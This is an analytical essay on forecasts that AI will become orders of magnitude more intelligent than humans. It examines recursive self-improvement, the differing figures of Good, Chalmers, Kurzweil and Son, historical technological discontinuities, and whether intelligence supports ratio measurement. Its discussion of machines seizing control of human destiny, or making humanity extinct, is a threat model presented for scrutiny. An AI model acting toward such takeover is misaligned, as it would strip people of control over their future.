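# Claims that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans: what they mean and what would support them

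## The claim and its sources

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans is a forecast about machines that improve themselves. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. People who make the forecast expect AI systems first to match a person across most intellectual work and then to take over the design of their own successors. Each generation would be better at this design work than the one before, gains would come faster, and the machines would eventually exceed humans in intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed small animals. The idea dates from the 1960s. Philosophers, computer scientists, an inventor and the head of a large investment company have since stated versions of it with very different numbers.

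Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far above human level across virtually all of them. The usual route from AGI to ASI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps to make the next. Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its successors on its own, as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did in a study published in June 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*. GPT-5.3-Codex is already an example of the looser sense. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the model had contributed to its own development by debugging training, managing deployment and analysing test results.

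### Thorstad's formulation

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who thinks the claim is false, states it carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a prediction that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a prediction that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He took this form from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by supporters and critics.

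Authors differ on which quantity is supposed to grow. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth and the density of energy flow in physical systems. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come near the human level, but he disputes the claims about how that intelligence will grow.

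Whether growth counts as "accelerating" depends on how it is measured. Going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is as fast as going from 2 to 4 in percentage terms, but only as fast as going from 2 to 3 in units. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates only when measured in units. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. He finds that most authors have something still faster in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

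Thorstad uses "discontinuity" to mean, roughly, that control over human destiny passes to machines. In the hopeful versions, the machines then copy living people into digital form, and in the grim ones they can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

Thorstad writes that opinions vary on how much more intelligent the machines would have to be, but that most advocates envisage a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He supports this with two texts, one by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel and one by David Chalmers. Only the first contains a number, and Chalmers uses the most intelligent human, not the average one, as his point of comparison.

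### From "far surpass" to trillions of trillions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the paper that nearly everyone quotes. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", but doesn't give a multiple of human intelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. The one large number he gave was for hardware. He wrote that computers would probably reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but thought the machine would still need to do a great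 many things in parallel.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, meaning a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, within decades at each step, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that some measure can assign a value of it to any system. He also stipulates that speed does not count, so a mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent.

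The mouse comparison is appealing because everyone can see that the distance is large, but it does not specify how large. Counting neurons gives one ratio, counting solved problems gives another, and Chalmers commits to neither measure.

The figure of two to three orders of magnitude comes from *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay by Loosemore and Goertzel that was included in the 2012 collection. They use H for human-level general intelligence and ask whether an AGI at 1H would go on to reach, "very loosely speaking", 100H or 1,000H. They stop there because anything beyond seems to them to strain our present concepts, but they do not rule out further growth. H is only a label, but the multiples get some meaning from the rate of discovery. At 100H or 1,000H, machines would produce new knowledge and inventions 100 or 1,000 times as fast as humans do now.

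They suggest that in a 1,000H world an AGI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a single day. For this example they assume that the whole factor of 1,000 lies in speed of thought, so one day of the machine's work equals 1,000 human days, or about 2.7 years. Einstein published the special theory in 1905, nine years after he left school and about ten years after he first puzzled over light at sixteen. At 1,000 times his speed, that work would take between three and four days, and reaching the general theory of 1915 would take about a week. To reach special relativity in one day, the machine would have to run about 3,300 to 3,650 times as fast as Einstein did.

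The example works on a charitable reading, in which the machine thinks around the clock, whereas Einstein slept, sat examinations and from 1902 had a job at the Swiss patent office. At a thousand times human speed, the machine does a thousand days of thinking in one day. That is 24,000 hours, or twelve years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, so one day is enough. But the machine also works over four times as many hours a year as a person, so it does more than 4,000 times as much work in a calendar year. In this example, "a thousand times" can therefore describe either the speed of thought or the work done per year, but not both.

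The error matters little, since developing relativity in four days would be about as strange as developing it in one. I worry more about whose abilities the example multiplies.

The slip matters little, since a world in which discovering relativity takes four days would be about as strange as one in which it takes a single day. It matters more whose thinking is sped up. An average physicist who thinks 1,000 times faster would do a great deal of physics but might not discover relativity. The example therefore sets 1H at Einstein's level, while elsewhere in the essay Loosemore and Goertzel give the value 1H to any human baby. The rate of discovery is also ambiguous. The unit H suggests that a machine would make discoveries 1,000 times as fast as one scientist, which would match the output of a large research institute. The phrase "1,000H world" suggests that machines would make them 1,000 times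 as fast as all of humanity, which would be a far greater change.

Loosemore and Goertzel disagree with Chalmers about whether a faster mind is more intelligent. They distinguish speed from depth but count both as increases in intelligence, and they think speed is the easier and more dependable one to achieve. By Chalmers's rule, their relativity machine is no more intelligent than Einstein, because it differs from him only in speed.

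They admit that no existing measure of general intelligence is precise, objectively defined and extensible far beyond the human range. They reply that an intelligence explosion is a qualitative idea and that common sense is enough. They say the machines would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches, but decline to say how far that is. This is reasonable for their main purpose, which is to argue that no bottleneck would stop the process. Without a scale, though, 100H and 1,000H are figures of speech. Eden has the same problem when he expects IQ to lose its meaning for minds "orders of magnitude more intelligent than us", because he does not name another scale on which to count the orders.

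The 2012 collection printed a short reply after each essay, and the futurist Peter Bishop wrote the one to Loosemore and Goertzel. He doubted their starting point, that an AGI must understand its own design. He argued that humans might build one without understanding themselves, and that if it were a neural network, perhaps neither they nor the machine would know how it worked. He also complained that Loosemore and Goertzel never say what rate would count as explosive. By his reckoning, the one known case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence has taken some 50,000 years, and he called going from there to 100H in a short but unspecified time "quite a stretch". The 50,000-year figure is weak evidence, since for nearly all of that time nobody was trying. His complaint about the rate is sound, because Loosemore and Goertzel would accept even a century-long climb to 1,000H as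 an explosion of sorts, which makes their claim hard to refute.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives much larger figures. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the singularity at 2045 and wrote that the non-biological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Unlike the others, this number is based on a calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. Kurzweil puts one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all living brains together at 10²⁶. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, each matching the capacity of all living brains. The calculation covers only the computing hardware produced in a year. It leaves out software, although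 Kurzweil says that hardware is not sufficient and that software matters more.

Kurzweil's other figures measure different things. In the first chapter of the same book, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he predicts that the non-biological part of our intelligence will reach trillions of trillions of times unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. The cover text of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, keeps the date of 2045 but gives a millionfold gain. This is the gain people would make over their former selves by connecting their brains to AI, so it doesn't lower his earlier figure of a billion.

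Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has said since at least 2024 that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than humans. At a shareholders' meeting on 21 June of that year, he said this would happen in ten years, as PYMNTS reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*. Fortune (2024) reported that he compared AI with the most intelligent person on the planet. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reported that he compared it with "human capabilities".

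Son's figures varied during 2026. In June he told the broadcaster CNBC that superintelligence would arrive within two years, and that AI could become ten times as capable as an ordinary person in many fields, Income Magazine reported. He addressed SoftBank's shareholders again on 24 June (The Next Web, *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’*, 2026), and again defined ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*. In the autumn, when a podcast host at the investment firm Blackstone reminded him of the 10,000 figure, he replied with a thousand and added that the definition did not matter (华尔街见闻, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*). The definition does matter because, for instance, on a test with a maximum score, nobody can do a thousand times better than a person who gets a tenth of the answers right. When Son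 (2026) introduced the era of ASI to investors in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, he wrote only that AI would "far surpass human intelligence".

| Date | Who | Size | Quantity said to grow | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | No number: "far surpass" | All intellectual activities | Any human, however clever |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 1,000,000,000, in 2045 | Non-biological intelligence, calculated as computing capacity produced in a year | All humans alive in 2005 |
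| 2005 | Kurzweil, in The Kurzweil Library | Trillions of trillions, by 2100 | Non-biological part of human intelligence | Unaided human intelligence |
| 2010 | Chalmers | No number: as a human to a mouse | Intelligence, speed excluded | The most intelligent human |
| 2011 | Loosemore and Goertzel | 100 to 1,000 | General intelligence, illustrated by rate of discovery | Human level (1H) |
| 2024 | Kurzweil | 1,000,000, by 2045 | Intelligence of people connected to AI | The same people without AI |
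| June 2024 | Son, in Fortune | 10,000 | "Smarter", no measure given | The most intelligent person |
| June 2026 | Son, in Income Magazine | 10, in many fields | Capability | An ordinary person |
| June 2026 | Son, in The Standard | 10,000 | "Smarter", no measure given | A human |
| Autumn 2026 | Son, in 华尔街见闻 | 1,000, within ten years | "Smarter", by any definition | Humans |

The numbers in the table span 23 orders of magnitude, from ten to about 10²⁴. They don't all estimate the same quantity, so averaging them or picking the middle one would make no sense. Matching figures are also weak evidence of agreement, since Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000 is a rate of discovery and Son's 1,000 has no stated scale.

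### Whether the gap or the break comes first

The authors also differ over the order of events. In Thorstad's formulation, the gap in intelligence comes first, and history breaks once machines are far enough ahead. Kurzweil gives the same order. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) summarises his view that a billionfold expansion of the intelligence of our human-machine civilisation "will result in" a singularity. By his figures, the computing capacity produced each year will match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he says this will not yet be the singularity because the expansion will not be profound enough. AI Impacts asks why a billionfold expansion should bring the break when parity would not. The reconstruction contains no answer, and the 2045 date depends on that threshold.

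Other authors put the break at the start. For Loosemore and Goertzel, the explosion begins on the day a sufficiently qualified AGI starts work at an AI laboratory. There is no gap between AI and human intelligence at that point, but intelligences have begun to make greater intelligences, which later leads to 100H or 1,000H. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) held that superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. He didn't specify how many times more intelligent than humans a "superhuman" intellect would be. Eden quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's remark that a tiny increment in problem-solving and group coordination let humans leave the other apes behind. If that is right, a large multiple may not be necessary.

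In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the rapid rise to superintelligence itself. The gap between AI and human intelligence is then the end point of the singularity, so his usage doesn't fit neatly into either order.

Someone who thinks a large intelligence gap would cause a break in human history must say how large a gap is enough, which requires a scale on which multiples mean something. If the break instead comes with the first machine that can improve on its own design, a ranking is enough. Good's argument is of this second kind, because it requires only that the machine beat the best human designers. The thousandfold gap is then a separate forecast, which could fail even if the break happened. A large gap could also arise without a break. Good already credited machines with the advantage in routine calculation in 1965, and that advantage has since grown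 by many orders of magnitude, but few people would date a break in human history from it.

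## What counts as a discontinuity in human history

Writers on AI use "discontinuity" and "singularity" for at least five things: a transfer of control over the future from people to machines, a date beyond which forecasters cannot predict, a lasting increase in the economy's growth rate, a technology's leap far above its own past trend, and, in mathematics, a point at which a formula for growth reaches infinity. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another, and even the Industrial Revolution, the usual precedent, fits only some of these definitions.

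### Control and foresight

Thorstad takes the hopeful version of the control sense from Chalmers. He takes the grim version, which includes the threat of extinction, from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). A natural test is whether enough people acting in agreement could still stop the machines or undo what the machines had done.

Thorstad describes the break in two different ways, though. In his introduction, it is a point beyond which our fate "depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". Later, it is the point at which machines are firmly in control of human destiny. The first version is much weaker. Since the Cold War, human fate has depended largely on how governments handle nuclear weapons, but the weapons don't control it. Only the stronger version matches what Bostrom fears. Neither version requires the change to be quick, so a handover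 that took two centuries would still count as a discontinuity.

The foresight sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 memorial article, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge made this a claim about prediction, saying that our old models no longer apply past the singularity. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. One could test for such a break by checking whether forecasts made before the supposed date did much worse after it than forecasts usually do over the same length of time. The result would depend partly on whose forecasts one used.

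Our ability to predict the future can also decline gradually. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates how fast effective compute is growing, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. It cautiously puts this growth at tenfold a year. The estimates it cites for the algorithmic part alone range from threefold to sixfold a year, and this twofold difference compounds to a factor of about 1,000 over ten years. The report concludes that the average forecast may then be of little use for decisions, even though nothing special has happened on any particular day.

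### A jump above the trend

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, gives the most exact definition. A discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it, which is a matter of judgement.

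The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on the same study and gives figures for explosives, measured by the weight of TNT needed to match a unit weight of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this measure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. For the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, it was around 4,500. If explosives had been improving by a constant percentage, they had doubled every 500 years and needed about eleven more doublings to reach that level, so the bomb came some 5,600 years early. If they had been improving by a constant amount, it came three million years early. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The bomb was plainly a discontinuity by any of these estimates, but in a milder case the choice of curve could determine whether there was one.

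A record can also jump when no technology has made a sudden advance. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts tracks the delivery of military payloads as a separate trend, and in that trend the flight was a jump of 351 years. But aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly 1,600 miles. Once planes had the range, the record rose in one step to reflect sixteen years of gains in speed.

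Intercontinental missiles broke the trend in a similar way in 1957. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted this, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds and a missile must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. So a development may break from a past trend and still be foreseeable.

AI Impacts found its cases by thinking of candidates, searching online and paying a bounty for suggestions, not by random sampling. It then looked for measures with enough historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen contained one of a century or more. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had large and robust jumps. Ten events produced these: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables,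 the flight of 1919, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1 per cent chance of one in any given decade. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, they regard their figures as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would still count after closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, and suspected that even this was too many. However, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in AI Impacts' trends, and Grace came to think they were more common than she had supposed, though still not very common.

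I would put more weight on where the jumps were.

The sixteen trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's purpose had a large jump. If AI follows this pattern, sudden leaps would be unremarkable on a narrow measure but rare in general usefulness. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors from 2010 to 2012, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. These two trends are weak evidence about AGI because each measures a single skill and ends years ago.

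### Whether to expect a jump near AGI

AGI might still be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for thinking so and finds none convincing, though the group treats the question as open.

The best-known reason to expect a discontinuity from AI is the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it could look like one to people living through it. The group objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would change its mind if quantitative models of this loop predicted very fast growth. That is a fair demand, and it makes the argument depend on measured rates of improvement.

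Another argument is that intelligence may be simple. If it depends mostly on one algorithm, finding that algorithm could bring a great deal of progress in one step. The group replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It also considers the possibility that deep learning, the method behind current AI, already is that algorithm. Further progress would then depend mostly on hardware, which has tended to grow steadily. A related argument is that small differences in brain size between people correlate with differences in intelligence, and these seem to make a large difference to, say, who can develop a new theory in physics. More hardware might therefore bring outsized gains. But if it did, developers would already be buying as much as they could, because it would be strange to leave the cheapest improvement until last.

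Another argument for a discontinuity is that software is easy to copy. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI could soon run an enormous number of copies. AI Impacts replies that a new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore only enlarge a jump that has some other cause. This reply holds only if the AI systems before the first AGI are almost as good as it is, which is the point in dispute.

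Several arguments turn on thresholds:

- A machine that replaces a person has to be adequate at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better at some parts. Self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to sell. The reply is that people usually adopt such abilities piecemeal, as drivers did with computer navigation. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't work for everything, since a driver cannot borrow a computer's speed of reaction.
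- A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. The reply is economic. If a gun were a hundred times more useful above a certain muzzle velocity, makers would spend up to a hundred times as much to get there, and the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Value for money would hardly jump.
- Humans run the world, so a machine slightly better than humans might be worth vastly more than one slightly worse. But people differ in skill and tasks differ in difficulty, so there is no single line to cross.

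AI Impacts supports its economic reply with the example of nuclear weapons, whose explosive power jumped per kilogram but not clearly per dollar. For anyone worried about control, the example supports the opposite conclusion, because after August 1945 one aircraft could destroy a city, regardless of the cost per tonne of TNT equivalent.

A new kind of thing might also start high. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built a series of narrower ones before it. AGI might likewise begin with a high score on some measure that didn't exist before. AI Impacts doubts that such a measure would be important, because important goals usually have broader measures on which people have already been making progress, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. One possible example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games with one method. It may have been a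 jump in the ability to play many games with a single system, but AI Impacts had not checked whether anyone had been trying hard to improve that ability.

Many of these replies rest on the rarity of jumps in general. If copying, simplicity or thresholds caused jumps, the reasoning goes, history would be full of them. But AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it wrote this, and its later count was much higher. The flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957 are both threshold cases. This evidence weakens the replies, but it gives no positive reason to expect a jump at AGI.

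### The Industrial Revolution as a rise in growth

The growth sense comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fits a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson found three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so each new period's growth rate was more than a hundred times the previous one. After another change of similar proportions, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson claimed only that the pattern weakly suggests this, and two transitions are a small basis for generalising. The world economy has also never sustained a 6.3-year doubling time, which would require growth of about 11.6 per cent a year. In Hanson's model, the present is still a mixture of farming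 and industry.

A break in this sense has occurred if growth settles at a much higher rate and stays there. The estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison let one check the Industrial Revolution:

| Period | Growth of world output, per cent a year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3 | about 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9 | about 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | about 33 years |
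| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | about 15 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | about 23 years |

The Industrial Revolution counts as a discontinuity because economic growth rose tenfold and has stayed high for well over a century. Some of the increase came from population growth, but growth in output per person also rose, from about 0.05 per cent a year before 1820 to 1.3 per cent between 1870 and 1913.

In the trend sense, the same event is small. After 1820, each year brought about three years of progress at the old rate, so after one year the world was two years ahead of its trend, far below AI Impacts' minimum of ten. Somebody with data for only 1820 and 1870 would see 150 years of progress in 50 and record a jump of 100 years, but only because the data for the years between were missing. The printing press is similar. The output of books in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every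 43, and Grace considers this faster growth a clearer effect of the press than any jump. Still, sharp changes of pace and jumps often occur together. Grace counted fifteen trends with a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

The results on the other tests are mixed. Humans stayed in control, although power shifted greatly between countries and classes. The future did become harder to predict. In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep most people poor, which described the preceding centuries fairly well but the next two badly. The Industrial Revolution's starting date is also uncertain. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts it at about 1700, using a model in which humanity had to clear six improbable "hard steps". Many histories start around 1760, and Maddison's world figures show little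 change before 1820. People living through such a break might not agree that it had begun.

### Formulas that reach infinity

In the mathematical sense, a discontinuity is the finite date at which a hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) fits such a curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy is less stable over the long run than a century of fairly steady growth suggests, and that it might explode or collapse, though he did not expect output to become infinite.

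Ben Garfinkel criticised such fits in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of output and population in the distant past are largely guesswork, so they can't show that growth rose smoothly with the size of the economy. They are also compatible with slow growth through most of the farming era and a single great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. The readings imply different futures. If growth follows a hyperbolic law, it should keep speeding up without any new cause. On Hanson's reading, the growth rate should hold steady until a new mode begins. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, we have no historical reason to expect a repeat. World growth was faster between 1950 and 1973 than it has been since, which is some evidence against a hyperbolic law.

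The best-documented forecast from such a curve concerned population. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if growth continued as it had for two millennia. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the hazards that limit it. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of past population, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In simplified form, the population is about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date in 2026. That gives 2.7 billion for 1960, which is close, and over 25 billion for 2020. The United Nations' estimate for 2024 is about 8.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026).

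The exact date was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe the forecast literally. Demographers immediately objected that a population can't double in less time than it takes to have a baby, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Yet for decades the formula predicted population more accurately than they did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) discusses an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The real population didn't fall below the formula's curve until around 1993.

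The slowdown showed earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper. The formula implied growth of 1.6 per cent in that year but almost 3 per cent by 1993, so the real population could stay near the curve for thirty years while its growth was already slowing. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a quantity is growing hyperbolically than the total is. The formula had also failed to describe earlier history. Birchenall notes that someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

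Von Foerster and his students had recommended halving the birth rate, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their forecast assumed that population would keep growing as it had, which turned out to be false because of factors their curve did not include.

The size of British warships also followed a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It lost money, and on many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years. Genewein and colleagues expect that friction will generally slow growth in finite systems long before the formula reaches infinity, turning the curve into an S. A mathematical singularity is thus a property of a model. It can suggest that growth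 is about to become very fast or that the model is about to fail, and the model's fit to past data isn't enough to determine which.

### Large changes without jumps

The size of a change and its abruptness are independent. Suppose AI rose from 1H to 1,000H over a century at a constant percentage rate, growing by a little over 7 per cent a year and doubling about every ten years. If it had already been improving at that rate, there would be no jump at any point. In telecommunications, the amount of information that people can send, multiplied by the distance, rose by many orders of magnitude between 1840 and 2015, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

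The Eiffel Tower is the opposite case. It was less than twice as tall as the tallest earlier structure, but record heights had barely increased since the pyramids, so AI Impacts measured a jump equal to roughly 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts does not count it among its ten robust discontinuities.

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate makes sudden jumps look small in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain overnight would be a discontinuity of only three years, too small for AI Impacts to list. A ten-year jump would require a factor of ten billion. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore compatible with events that would seem very abrupt to everyone involved.

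Genewein and colleagues think the arrival of AGI may not be one great step. They expect current AI systems, already superhuman in many respects, to far exceed humans at many tasks by the time they match humans at most others, so no single day would stand out. If progress then continued or sped up, people would face a series of transformative changes as AI brought breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another.

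Some of these changes would not need more capable machines. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and less than a thousand dollars in ten. As the price fell, governments and large companies would be able to afford the same abilities first, and later almost anyone could.

Genewein and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they also allow that AGI may matter no more than the internet did. They don't say how many changes there would be or how far apart. Ten transformations in fifty years would give institutions some time to adjust between them, while ten in two years would be hard to tell from a single step.

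## Whether intelligence can be measured in multiples

The claim that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person states a ratio, and many scales don't support ratios. Diamond is rated 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness and talc is rated 1, but that doesn't mean diamond is ten times as hard, because the scale only ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Multiples of intelligence make sense only if intelligence scores are more like lengths in metres than like Mohs ratings.

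### Rank, interval and ratio

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the classification of measurement scales that textbooks still teach. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had argued for seven years over whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and then asked how much one can change the numbers on a scale before they no longer serve their purpose.

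An ordinal scale gives only rank, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences also represent equal amounts, but the unit and the zero point can be changed, as they both are when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, which means none of the quantity is present, so only the unit can be changed.

Water at 100 °C is about 1.15 times as hot as water at 50 °C, not twice as hot. That ratio comes from the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero and puts the two temperatures at about 373 and 323. The ratio is 2 in Celsius and 1.74 in Fahrenheit (212 to 122), but those figures depend on where somebody chose to put the zero. Comparisons between differences don't depend on the zero. The step from 0 to 50 °C is as large as the step from 50 to 100 °C, and in Fahrenheit both are 90 degrees.

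Stevens placed intelligence among the ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". He thought it unnecessary to say what zero intelligence would mean, because people differ much less from one another than from zero, just as everyday temperatures differ much less from one another than from absolute zero. Schoolchildren can be ranked without defining zero, but a claim that one intelligence is a multiple of another requires it. Stevens was cautious even about the intervals, and his 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standardised test scores as interval measures with a question mark.

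His classification has critics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software rely on it without addressing the old objections. That dispute is about how to analyse data, and even if the critics are right, their arguments would not establish a zero point for intelligence.

### How an IQ score comes about

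An IQ score is a person's rank within a large sample, converted to a standard scale. As the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen explains in *Clocking the mind* (2006), the makers of a test count how many questions each person in the sample answers correctly. They either choose questions of suitable difficulty so that the counts form a bell curve, or convert each person's rank to the matching position on a bell curve. Then they set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. Someone who scores higher than 97.7 per cent of the sample is two standard deviations above average and gets an IQ of 130.

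Jensen finds it plausible that intelligence follows a bell curve, since height and brain weight roughly do, but he says there is no compelling proof. If this assumption is right, IQ is an interval scale. It still has no true zero, because its average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. On the scale Jensen gives for the SAT, an American college entrance test, people with IQs of 130 and 100 would score 700 and 500, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.3. In standard deviations from the average, their scores are 2 and 0, which give no ratio.

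An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average, not twice an IQ of 100. On the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and that is more than nine times the number of people now alive. By rank alone, the most intelligent of the world's 8.2 billion people would have an IQ of about 195. These figures come from the formula for the curve, since no test sample is anywhere near that large. For very high scores on its test for children, Pearson added only 108 highly gifted children to its usual sample and kept the results consistent with the bell curve, according to its *WISC–V Technical Report 6 Extended Norms*.

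IQ scores lose their meaning far outside the human range. An IQ of 1,000, ten times the average, would belong to one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If a machine outscored everyone, its IQ could show that it ranked first but not how far ahead it was.

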